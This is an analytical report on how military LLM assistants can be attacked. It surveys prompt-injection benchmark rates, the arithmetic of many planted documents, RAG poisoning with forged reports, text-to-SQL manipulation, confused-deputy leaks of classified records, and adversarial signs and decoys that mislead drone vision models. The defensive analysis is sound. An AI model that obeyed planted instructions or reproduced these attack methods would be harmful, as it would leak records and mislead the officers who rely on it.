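He could reply that summarising captured papers for a commander is an operational task, which his rule already excludes. The rule is sound if read that strictly, but it then excludes much of what armies have bought LLMs to do, including Maven's LLM tools in a targeting cell and the whole of the Pentagon's Agent Network. Task names are therefore a poor basis for the rule. Summarising a leave roster and summarising an intercepted message are the same operation for the software but carry very different risks. It would be better to ask who could have written the text,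 what the model can do besides answer, and what a reader will do because of the answer.

### How often attacks succeed

In a typical test, testers give an agent an ordinary job, such as fixing code or handling email, and hide an instruction in something it must read to do the job. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden instruction. Testers report either the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, or the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

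An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes an early public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, with 50 agents from ten laboratories. Attackers caused a violation in about 4 per cent of conversations, but they eventually broke every agent.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) later organised a contest on indirect injection alone. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes that test AI. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Attackers also had to keep the user from noticing. This is relevant to military use because an officer who sees a strange answer may check the source, but has no reason to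 do so when a hijacked assistant gives a normal-looking answer.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and the record is most detailed for Anthropic's Claude. In late 2025 a very strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rates against some rival models were as high as 92 per cent. By July 2026 attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. That test used 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios that involved coding, other tools and control of a computer screen, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

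The attacks in the 2025 and 2026 tests may have differed in difficulty, so the drop from 33.6 to 2.0 per cent may not all be progress. It is safer to compare models on the 2026 test alone, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 per cent, ten times that of Opus 5, so a headquarters could not assume that a model was adequate just because it was recent.

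In December Gray Swan published results for newer models. Injection attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3 per cent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the low scores more believable. It also refers to version 2.0 of the injection test, so these figures may not be comparable with those from July.

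| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, late 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, mid-2026 | not reported | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, mid-2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, mid-2026 | not reported | 20.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | not reported | 2.3% within 15 |
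| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, December 2026 | not reported | 94.3% within 15 |

According to Palantir's Shyam Sankar, the Pentagon now uses both Google's models and Nvidia's, so the gap between them matters. The public record does not show which version of Nvidia's Nemotron the Pentagon uses, for what tasks, or with what safeguards. A customer who runs an open-weight model on its own machines can add safeguards, so the 94.3 per cent figure may be a poor guide to the security of the finished system. But the customer has to add them, and Palantir presents models as interchangeable parts, which looks doubtful on this measure.

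OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of attacks typed by a user and 97.13 per cent of indirect attacks, which arrive through outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same pattern in the company's previous generation of models. An enemy outside the network can use only indirect attacks, so the relevant failure rate for a headquarters is the higher one, about 2.87 per cent.

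An agent's task matters about as much as the model it runs on. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, rising to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Added safeguards only reduced that to 57.1 per cent. Models' rankings can also reverse between settings. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test, where attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. It did better in Anthropic's own browser test, where attacks succeeded 0.93 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for Opus 5.

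With two extra layers of protection switched on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the browser test's 129 scenarios. That is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if attackers could succeed in 2.3 per cent of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still show no successes about one time in 20.

Some companies that sell AI security services report much higher rates. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the two best models in Gray Swan's December results. These firms have a commercial interest in alarming results, and they chose scenarios in which they expected models to fail. Their successful attacks still show that a score of 2 or 3 per cent applies only to the attacks and jobs tested. Nearly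 all of the published jobs are office work, coding or web browsing. A model that ignores a planted order in an email could do better or worse with one in a translated field report, and a headquarters would have to test that for itself.

### What repetition does to a small rate

A success rate below 1 per cent sounds safe, and for a single document it may be. An enemy can plant many documents. Suppose that each planted item has a 0.5 per cent chance of working, so that it fails with probability 0.995. If the enemy plants 500 items and each succeeds or fails independently of the rest, all of them fail with probability 0.995⁵⁰⁰, which is about 0.08. The chance that at least one works is

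1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

or about 92 per cent. In general, *n* independent items that each work with probability *p* give a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the 0.2 per cent that Opus 5 achieved on one attempt, 500 items would still give 63 per cent. To keep the total risk from 500 items below 1 per cent, the rate for each would have to be about 1 in 50,000, a hundred times lower than Opus 5's.

Five hundred is not a large number for a modern headquarters. Maven processes roughly 6 million pages a day, and if one in 10,000 contained a planted order, 600 such pages would arrive daily. This gives only a sense of scale, because nobody has published how many of those pages an LLM reads or how many come from an enemy.

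The calculation's weak point is its assumption that each planted item succeeds or fails independently. Planted items resemble each other, and a model that resists a trick once will probably resist it again. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Two automated attack tools produced thousands of successful injections against a small model, but many were the same few tricks in new words. The researchers retrained the model on each tool's collection and then attacked it with methods that were not in its training. The most effective of these methods succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection, of 7,132 attacks, and in 11 against the version trained on the smaller one, of 4,282. The test was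 small, but three of the team's four set-ups gave the same pattern.

When attempts are similar, at least one success is less likely than the formula implies. If attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 had been independent, a success rate of 4.7 per cent for one attempt would have meant 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. For Opus 5, the rate within 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, compared with the 3 per cent expected if attempts were independent. Some combinations of attack and task are easy for the attacker and others are nearly hopeless, and repeating a hopeless attempt gains little.

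Suppose, as an extreme case, that 0.5 per cent of tricks always work, the rest never do, and the enemy plants 500 copies of one trick chosen at random. The chance that at least one copy succeeds is then 0.5 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if each copy succeeded or failed independently. But if one copy works, all 500 do, so the average number of successes is 2.5 in both cases. For an army that runs one model in many headquarters, months without an incident would therefore be poor evidence of safety, and the first failure could occur everywhere at once.

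A competent enemy would choose its trick deliberately, however, which raises the risk again. The same university team also trained small models to resist injection, after which stock attacks succeeded less than half a per cent of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks that the team had picked as known weak spots, Help Net Security reports. Those tasks were harder to defend than average, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that testing with only stock attacks can miss a lot.

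Attackers also vary in skill, and a state can hire skilled ones. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026 that covered several kinds of attack, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, but only about a quarter of the participants broke any model.

The enemy can also practise on models other than the brigade's own assistant. It can download an open-weight model or pay for access to a commercial one, try thousands of versions of an attack in private, and plant only the best. Zou found that 15 to 50 per cent of successful attacks also worked on other models. According to NIST, whose AI centre helped to analyse one of the Gray Swan contests, attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. An enemy who can beat the best commercial model therefore has a good chance against a less resistant one inside a closed network. David C advises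 defenders to watch for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need to refine their method, but the brigade will not see those failures if the enemy refines its method elsewhere.

The enemy's rehearsal will still be imperfect because the enemy does not know the brigade's standing instructions, what else the system will retrieve with the planted text, or what protection the contractor has added. The enemy also cannot read the assistant's answers, so it rarely learns whether an attempt worked unless the order moves something visible. For example, if the planted sentence directs the drone to a particular crossroads, a soldier with binoculars can report whether it went there.

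## Database assistants: false answers, leaked records and excessive access

The captured folder can mislead the brigade even if it contains no planted order, as long as its movement schedule reaches the model's context and looks like an answer to the officer's question. The assistant can do harm by giving a false answer or showing people records they should not see, even if it does not launch a drone or change a record.

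### From question to answer

To find out which vehicles have moved near the bridge since dawn, the assistant queries a table of radar and camera tracks and searches the written reports and captured papers. Its SQL query for the table might be:

```
SELECT time, vehicle_type, sensor
FROM tracks
WHERE metres_from_bridge < 1000
  AND time >= '05:40'
```

The model chose 1,000 metres and 05:40 to interpret the officer's words "near" and "since dawn". The database returns only the rows that meet both conditions, so the answer will omit a convoy that halted 1,200 metres away, and the officer may never learn why.

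Before any search, software splits the documents into chunks of a few hundred words. The semantic search then selects the *K* chunks most similar to the question. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that compares each of these chunks with the question in detail and keeps the ones that answer it best. The remaining chunks and the rows from the table go into the language model's context, and the model writes its answer from both.

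A designer could make the ranking account for the author's reliability, so that patrol reports appear above captured papers. This would also lower the ranking of genuine captured papers.

### Documents written to be found

Researchers call this way of answering retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and they call planting false text in the collection poisoning. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) worked out that a planted text must meet two conditions. It must rank among the top *K* for the attacker's target question and lead the model to the attacker's answer.

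They tested this on three public collections of about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, with 100 questions for each. The simulated attacker could not read the collection or use the model, but could add five false texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions. With GPT-4 the rates were 97, 93 and 92 per cent.

Millions of genuine texts gave so little protection because the model received only five texts per question. In the smallest collection, 96 per cent of the texts returned by the search were planted, so the model had almost no true information to compare them with. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticises the method because it works only when false texts outnumber those with the correct answer in the search results, which an enemy who leaves one folder in a truck cannot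 be sure of achieving.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore planted only one document per question, and their attack succeeded 61 to 91 per cent of the time against four small open-weight models. But they tested it on only a sample of each public collection, with between 115 and 9,139 genuine passages instead of millions. Success was lowest, at 61 to 63 per cent, in the largest sample. This fits the idea that competition from genuine texts makes the attack harder, although the questions also differed between samples.

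*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) found that models accepted a fabricated claim 88.1 per cent of the time when one of ten search results was false, and at least 98 per cent of the time when five or more were. Apparently, false texts don't need to be in the majority if the other results fail to refute them. The brigade may have only one document about traffic on a particular bridge on a particular morning, and if the enemy wrote it, no other document will contradict it.

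Other work suggests that laboratory figures overstate the danger from ready-made attacks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and found that their success dropped sharply on expanded versions of the usual test collections. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that cutting documents into chunks, as real systems do, can split the planted message, and that a reranker tends to discard the fragments. At the smallest chunk size, the best chunk from three older attacks typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question. The researchers' own attack, designed for chunking, kept about 80 per cent.

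This gives the brigade only limited reassurance, because rerankers give higher scores to short passages that answer the question directly. A one-page movement schedule fits that description whether it is genuine or forged.

### Which results hold for newer models

The highest success rates come from tests of models from about 2023, and there is less evidence for recent ones. One of the four models Lu and colleagues tested, Qwen3-4B, dates from 2025. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also from 2025. One of that study's researchers works for the French defence company Thales, and the European Defence Fund paid for part of the work. Neither study tested a leading commercial model of 2026.

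Pereira and colleagues tested 432 combinations of model, search method and database, which let them estimate how much each choice matters. The choice of model mattered most. The attack success rate was on average 17 percentage points higher with gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout, which declined to answer more often. Officers may find these refusals irritating, but declining is the right response when an answer would rest on a single unsupported paper.

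Compared with simple keyword matching, a search that compares meanings lowered the attack's success rate by 7 points, and one that follows links between related documents lowered it by 14. Adding a clean second copy of the database lowered the rate by 4 points, but poisoning both copies removed the benefit. Retrieving five passages instead of two made the planted text more likely to appear in the results.

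*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested eight models from four vendors with a planted passage of at most 100 words. The attack's success depended strongly on the model, and none of the five defences tested worked in every setting. These included instructions to be sceptical, voting among separate groups of passages, and comparing the passages with what the model had learned in training. The researchers suggest that newer models may resist the attack better because they make this last comparison more aggressively.

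That resistance may not carry over to a headquarters. The test questions are about public facts, such as who played a part in a film, and a model may have learned the right answers in training, but it could not have learned there which vehicles crossed a bridge this morning. A headquarters that chose its model by its score on public facts could therefore overestimate its protection. Planting false reports in its own exercises would give it a better estimate.

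### False reports with no instruction in them

An injection filter checks for text meant to direct the model. The forged schedule contains only times, unit numbers and the name of a bridge, as a genuine schedule would, so the filter does not detect it.

An enemy loses little by planting false statements instead of instructions. In the smallest collection Zou and colleagues tested, planted instructions succeeded 62 per cent of the time, while false statements written so that the search would find them succeeded 97 per cent of the time. False statements written without regard to the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, although the software retrieved only about half of them. Statements of this second kind always succeeded in the 5.2-million-text collection. A forger who knows nothing about language models could therefore deceive one, at least one of that generation.

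An accurate document can also mislead the assistant if it answers a slightly different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave search agents such documents, and the agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3. Enemy soldiers could leave a real schedule for the day before, or for the next bridge downstream. In tests, these accurate documents had a much smaller effect than forged ones, but checking their authenticity would not reveal the problem.

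Radar data can contradict the forged schedule, but the officer learns of the conflict only if the assistant reports it. To produce a smooth summary, the assistant may dismiss the conflict, for example by assuming that the vehicles passed outside radar coverage. Designers can reduce this risk by showing the radar result and the document's claim separately.

An enemy can also fake corroboration by planting the same crossing in the folder, in an unencrypted radio call and in a local social media post. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) treats this false agreement as a separate type of attack, because an agent may wrongly treat the sources as independent. It also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent rejects genuine sources along with the fabricated one. If one forgery led the brigade's staff to ignore captured papers, the enemy would have made several hundred genuine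 documents useless with very little effort.

### Manipulated queries

The table of tracks is harder for the enemy to forge, but hostile text can influence the query that the model writes to access it. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) describes an early version of this attack, in which researchers put database commands into ordinary-looking questions. The resulting queries leaked settings and deleted an administration database on the researchers' own test system. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) tested seven models and found that web applications built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting LLMs to other software, were highly susceptible to such attacks.

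An attacker no longer needs to know SQL, because the model will translate a malicious request written in plain language. Parameterised queries also protect less than they do on an ordinary website, because an attacker who influences the model can change the structure of the commands it writes.

In most published attacks, the attacker types the question, which the brigade's enemy cannot do. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that an attacker could instead place an instruction inside a database record that the model reads later. An agent that runs several queries in a row could read that record in one step and follow the instruction when it writes the next query. In the brigade's case, the "remarks" field of a record made from a captured document could carry such an instruction.

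The survey recommends running queries in read-only mode and checking them before they run. Read-only mode prevents deletion, but it doesn't stop the model from changing 1,000 metres to 100 or leaving out one of the sensors. The altered query is still valid, so the database answers it correctly and the officer reads that nothing has moved. If the software shows the query's conditions in words next to the answer ("within 100 metres, cameras only"), an officer who knows no SQL has a fair chance of noticing the error.

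The published tests used web applications and trial databases, so they show that the attack works but not how often it would work on a military network.

### What a read-only assistant can give away

An assistant with read-only access to a database can still reveal the records it reads. For secret records to leak to the enemy, the assistant must have access to them, something must cause it to include them in its output, and that output must reach the enemy.

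Suppose the officer asks the assistant for a summary of the morning's activity to send to a partner unit, whose network the enemy can read. A planted sentence in the folder causes the assistant to add the positions of the brigade's own observation posts. These look like normal detail for such a summary, so the officer skims the text, finds it accurate and sends it.

Leaks can also happen without an enemy's help. If the officer asks why the staff think the far bank is quiet, the assistant may quote an intercepted radio call. The answer is accurate and useful, but it reveals that the brigade can listen to that radio. Anyone who forwards it exposes a source that may have taken months to develop.

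### Acting for whoever wrote the text

A database assistant can act as a confused deputy, using its own permissions on behalf of an enemy who has no account on the brigade's network and so could not query an ordinary database. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a typical case. The attacker is an outside web user without direct access to the database, but the chatbot's account can read every table and run any type of SQL command. Because the chatbot has sufficient permissions, the database runs the query.

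Access rules need to account for the officer, the assistant and the author of the text. If the database checks only whether the assistant's account may read a record, and that account has access to records the officer is not cleared to read, the officer can obtain them by asking the assistant. A better system approves a request only if both the officer and the assistant's account may read the record.

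This rule stops officers from exceeding their own access, but it only partly limits the enemy. The enemy who wrote the captured paper has no clearance, but the paper can still influence the assistant's requests for any record in *A* ∩ *U*. The database can identify the session a request came from, but not which sentence in the context caused the model to make it. What the enemy can obtain therefore depends on how much the assistant may read on the officer's behalf, so security engineers try to give such software only the permissions its job requires.

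### Classification labels and source links

Armies label records by how much damage their disclosure would do, with levels such as unclassified, secret and top secret. The labels control who may read a record. Information may generally move to a higher level but not to a lower one. For example, an analyst on a secret network may read public social media posts, but a person with no clearance may not read the analyst's report.

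This arrangement lets text that an enemy wrote or posted in public travel legitimately to the networks that hold secret records. An LLM assistant that answers from both puts them into one context, where the hostile text can influence what the model does with those records. If the assistant combines more classification levels, its least trustworthy source can affect how it handles more records.

Labels still give strong protection if the software applies them before retrieval. A record that never enters the model's context cannot leak from it, even if an attacker has planted instructions in other text the model reads. Telling the model to keep a record secret is much weaker protection, because other text in the context may override that instruction. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*, the service's chatbot CamoGPT can process classified data on the military's secret network,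 SIPRNet, and unclassified information on another network, NIPRNet. Running a separate copy of an assistant on each network would keep secret records out of unclassified answers, but hostile text from the unclassified network could still reach the secret copy.

The answer also needs a classification label. Any retrieved passage may have influenced it, so the cautious rule is to give it the highest label among those passages. If one of ten passages is a secret intercept, the whole answer becomes secret, even unclassified details such as the weather. Drone crews without the clearance could not read it, and a hurried officer would be tempted to retype the harmless parts. The rule can also set the label too low. Records of fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and road closures may each be unclassified, but together they can reveal the date of an attack.

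A classification label does not show whether a record is true. The brigade might mark the captured schedule secret to hide that it has the folder, and if the schedule is forged, the marking could make it look more authoritative.

Source links let the officer open the passage behind a statement and check whether the model invented or distorted it. A link marked "captured document, abandoned truck" might also lead the officer to question the source. But a link shows only that the passage exists. The passage may be forged, and five links may lead back to the same forger. If the assistant answers that nothing has moved, the officer has no passage to check.

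### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control memo

The US Army's new command network shows how wide access can become. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril a $100 million contract to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies as partners. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, an Army chief technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that it should be treated as "very high risk".

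According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, which carried Reuters' account of the memo, any authorised user could open all applications and data regardless of clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli warned that an enemy might gain lasting, undetectable access. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes a complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

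The memo's reported findings are ordinary failures of access control and software review. They do not concern an LLM, but they determine how much data an injected model could reach. If someone had connected an assistant to the prototype in that state, with the access of any authorised user, *U* would have included every record on the platform. Restricting the assistant to the officer's own permissions would not have reduced *U*. Without logs, investigators would have struggled to establish which records the assistant had read and who had asked for them.

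Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with its concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which does not contradict the memo's criticisms of access rules and other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters that the developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities (*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk*, 2025).

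Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, replied that the company had turned on features that Lattice already had but the first prototype did not include, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*. His account makes a quick repair believable, but it also means that a product can have good access controls while the version soldiers use runs without them. The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to the memo itself and said officials should have raised such concerns in conversation. A conversation may well lead to a faster repair, but later reviewers can check the repair against a written finding.

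At a November press briefing, transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), programme leader Joseph Welch said that new software could now join the approved network in days instead of nearly a year. He also said that Army data was becoming accessible at every level of command. Wider access is the purpose of NGC2, and it makes the rules on who may read which data more important.

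About 10,000 soldiers tested NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), they liked its live tracking of friendly positions and some of its AI applications, but complained of overheating equipment, lost connections and applications that did not show all the data they needed. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that NGC2 by then combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the network. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving unusually and isolated it automatically, a clear improvement on its earlier version, which kept no logs of the system's users.

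The Army has declared the prototyping phase over and is expanding the network. In October it awarded Anduril a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion, beginning with I Corps, a headquarters for the Pacific (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Nine companies received another $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

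Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, describes plans for AI tools that sort through staff information to reduce soldiers' workload. Code scans can find flaws in such a tool's software, but they would not flag an assistant with sound code whose account can read every record. The Army would therefore have to review each assistant's permissions separately.

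## Images and signals that mislead or command

Before acting on the captured schedule, the officer sends a drone to look at the bridge it names. But the enemy wrote the schedule and can stage what the drone will see there.

### How sensor data reaches a model

Some systems, like the brigade's, use a detector to reduce camera images to labels before a language model receives anything. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy explains that a detector learns from many labelled pictures to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with each label. It can output only the labels on its list, so if somebody paints an order on a truck, an ordinary detector still outputs "truck" and the language model never receives the words.

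Radar echoes likewise reach the assistant only as rows in the table of tracks. A transcript of intercepted speech, however, keeps the words, so an order that the enemy speaks on an open radio channel can work like a written one.

Other systems give the picture itself to a vision-language model. *Towards Accurate UAV Image Perception* (2025) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the model takes a drone image and a written prompt and returns an answer, a yes or no, or the location of an object. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write such a model as

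*y* = *f*ₗ(*f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*))

Here *f*ᵥ converts the image *I* into lists of numbers, *f*ₜ does the same for the prompt *p*, and the language model *f*ₗ generates the output *y* from both. Training gives images and words the same kind of representation, so words inside the image can influence the output much as words in the prompt do.

Many designs mix the two approaches. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated drone that chooses its own emergency landing site. Conventional software estimates depth from the downward camera, looks for flat areas and crops up to five of them from the image. A vision-language model ranks the crops, then checks the top-ranked site again in a closer image once the drone has moved. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, helps convert the chosen spot in the image into a position on the ground.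 The researchers assume that the camera and LiDAR are trustworthy during the landing, but a camera that works perfectly will still transmit the image of a misleading sign.

### Decoys, patterns and readable text

A decoy is a fake object that looks like a real one. A detector that labels an inflatable tank "tank" is working as trained, and a person looking at the same picture might label it the same way.

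A misclassification pattern changes the appearance of a real object so that the detector gives it the wrong label or no label. The pattern may be paint, a printed panel or an improvised covering. People can usually still recognise the object.

Readable text in the scene can contain a false statement or an order. Unlike decoys and patterns, which would threaten the same drone even without a language model, this attack needs a language model that connects written words with its task.

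Some text attacks resemble misclassification because the text acts as a false label rather than a command. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes cases in which a printed word overrides what a model would otherwise recognise, so the model gives an object the name written on it. The SCAM benchmark tested 99 vision-language models on such pictures, and their accuracy fell by 26 per cent on average.

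### Decoys and patterns in Ukraine

Russia uses inflatable jets, tanks and missile launchers made in China, according to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, which draws on an investigation by The Daily Telegraph. Some of the aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars. The number Russia has bought is not publicly known. Its imports from China in the relevant customs category came to at least $121.8 million, but that category also includes camping equipment.

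By November 2026 Russian troops were also placing uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns beside roads in occupied Ukraine, probably to distract drones that find targets by machine vision. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* adds that there is no reliable data on whether this works. Ukraine has its own decoys, including jet-powered drones built to look like cruise or ballistic missiles on radar, according to Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy*, a second-hand account of a CNN report.

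In May 2026, photographs showed Russian lorries covered in black-and-white stripes, a revival of the "dazzle" paint that navies used in the First World War. The stripes were apparently meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made strike drone whose software helps to pick out vehicles. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint makes a lorry look unlike the images the software was trained on. He expects any one design to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the software on thousands of striped lorries. The Russians can then change the pattern, and a later photograph already shows a swirling design.

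According to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, the Ukrainian publication Defence Express doubts that the paint matters much, because a human operator would attack a striped lorry anyway and might not notice the stripes through a thermal camera. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, also says that a human authorises every strike. This objection is strong for a lorry already on the operator's screen, but weaker if software chooses which objects to show the operator, because a person may never see a lorry that the software fails to flag.

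The best field evidence that a pattern can mislead computer vision comes from Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base, which satellite images showed in August 2023 with old tyres laid over their wings and fuselages. Technology officials at US Central Command later confirmed that the tyres could confuse the computer vision in Ukrainian cruise missiles, according to Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026). The officials gave no success rate, and even published wartime figures might not settle the matter. In 1918 the British Admiralty compared dazzle-painted ships with plain ones, according to Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026). The enemy attacked the painted ships slightly more often, in 1.47 per cent of sailings against 1.12 per cent, but sank a smaller share of those it hit.

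Researchers can compute a pattern that makes a particular model fail, which is a more refined attack than stripes. Laboratory studies report how often such patterns work, but give little evidence that they would work as often outdoors. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) simulated printed panels on vehicles seen from above, using only colours that a real printer could produce. Against one model that labels every pixel, and whose inner workings the simulated attacker knew, the panel succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. Against four detectors that draw boxes around objects, it did at most 2.6 percentage points better than an ordinary panel of the same size.

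The researchers then printed a panel, put it on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at scaled distances. The detector still found the vehicle in all 21 tests within the simulated range. These tests are too few to rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate that the simulation gave for views from nearly overhead, because even a panel with a true success rate of 13.3 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of failing all 21 times (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05). Two earlier studies that Shrestha and colleagues cite also found printed patterns much harder to use in the real world than on a screen, so the panel's poor performance is probably not due to chance.

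### Signs that changed a vehicle's course

Burbano and colleagues studied attacks that use readable text. Their attacker can place a sign, poster or screen where the camera will see it, but cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software. The attacker knows the vehicle's task and system prompt, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. The brigade's enemy could test signs in much the same way, but would not know the assistant's system prompt.

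The researchers used four settings:

- A drone must make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and a sign on the crowded roof makes it look like the right choice.
- A car has stopped for people on a crossing, and a sign tells it to move.
- A drone searches for a police car, and a civilian car carries a police marking.
- A small robotic vehicle faces an obstacle, with a printed sign on the obstacle or beside it.

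The paper's introduction gives peak success rates of 95.5 per cent in aerial tracking, 81.8 per cent in driving, 72.8 per cent in drone landing and at least 87 per cent on the robotic vehicle. In its detailed results, the tracking rate is slightly lower, at 92 to 92.5 per cent.

The researchers measured those peaks for the three simulated settings on the same pictures they used to prepare the signs. An enemy seldom knows the exact view a drone will have, so results on new pictures are more informative. The table gives those results for the two models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open-weight InternVL2.5. The "no sign" columns show how often each model gave the attacker's preferred answer when the picture had no sign in it.

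| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, new pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking, new pictures | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, new pictures | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign beside obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

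GPT-4o was more easily misled than InternVL, which the researchers attributed to GPT-4o's better reading of text. In the driving test, InternVL made the attacker's choice a third of the time even with no sign in view, which makes the attack look less effective and the model less reliable.

Plain signs often failed to change the model's decision. In two driving examples, a person held up a sign telling the car to go, and GPT-4o still chose to stop for the pedestrians. One of those signs succeeded after the researchers changed its colours but not its wording. A soldier who paints an order on a wall therefore cannot rely on it working, but an enemy with time to test designs beforehand would be more likely to succeed.

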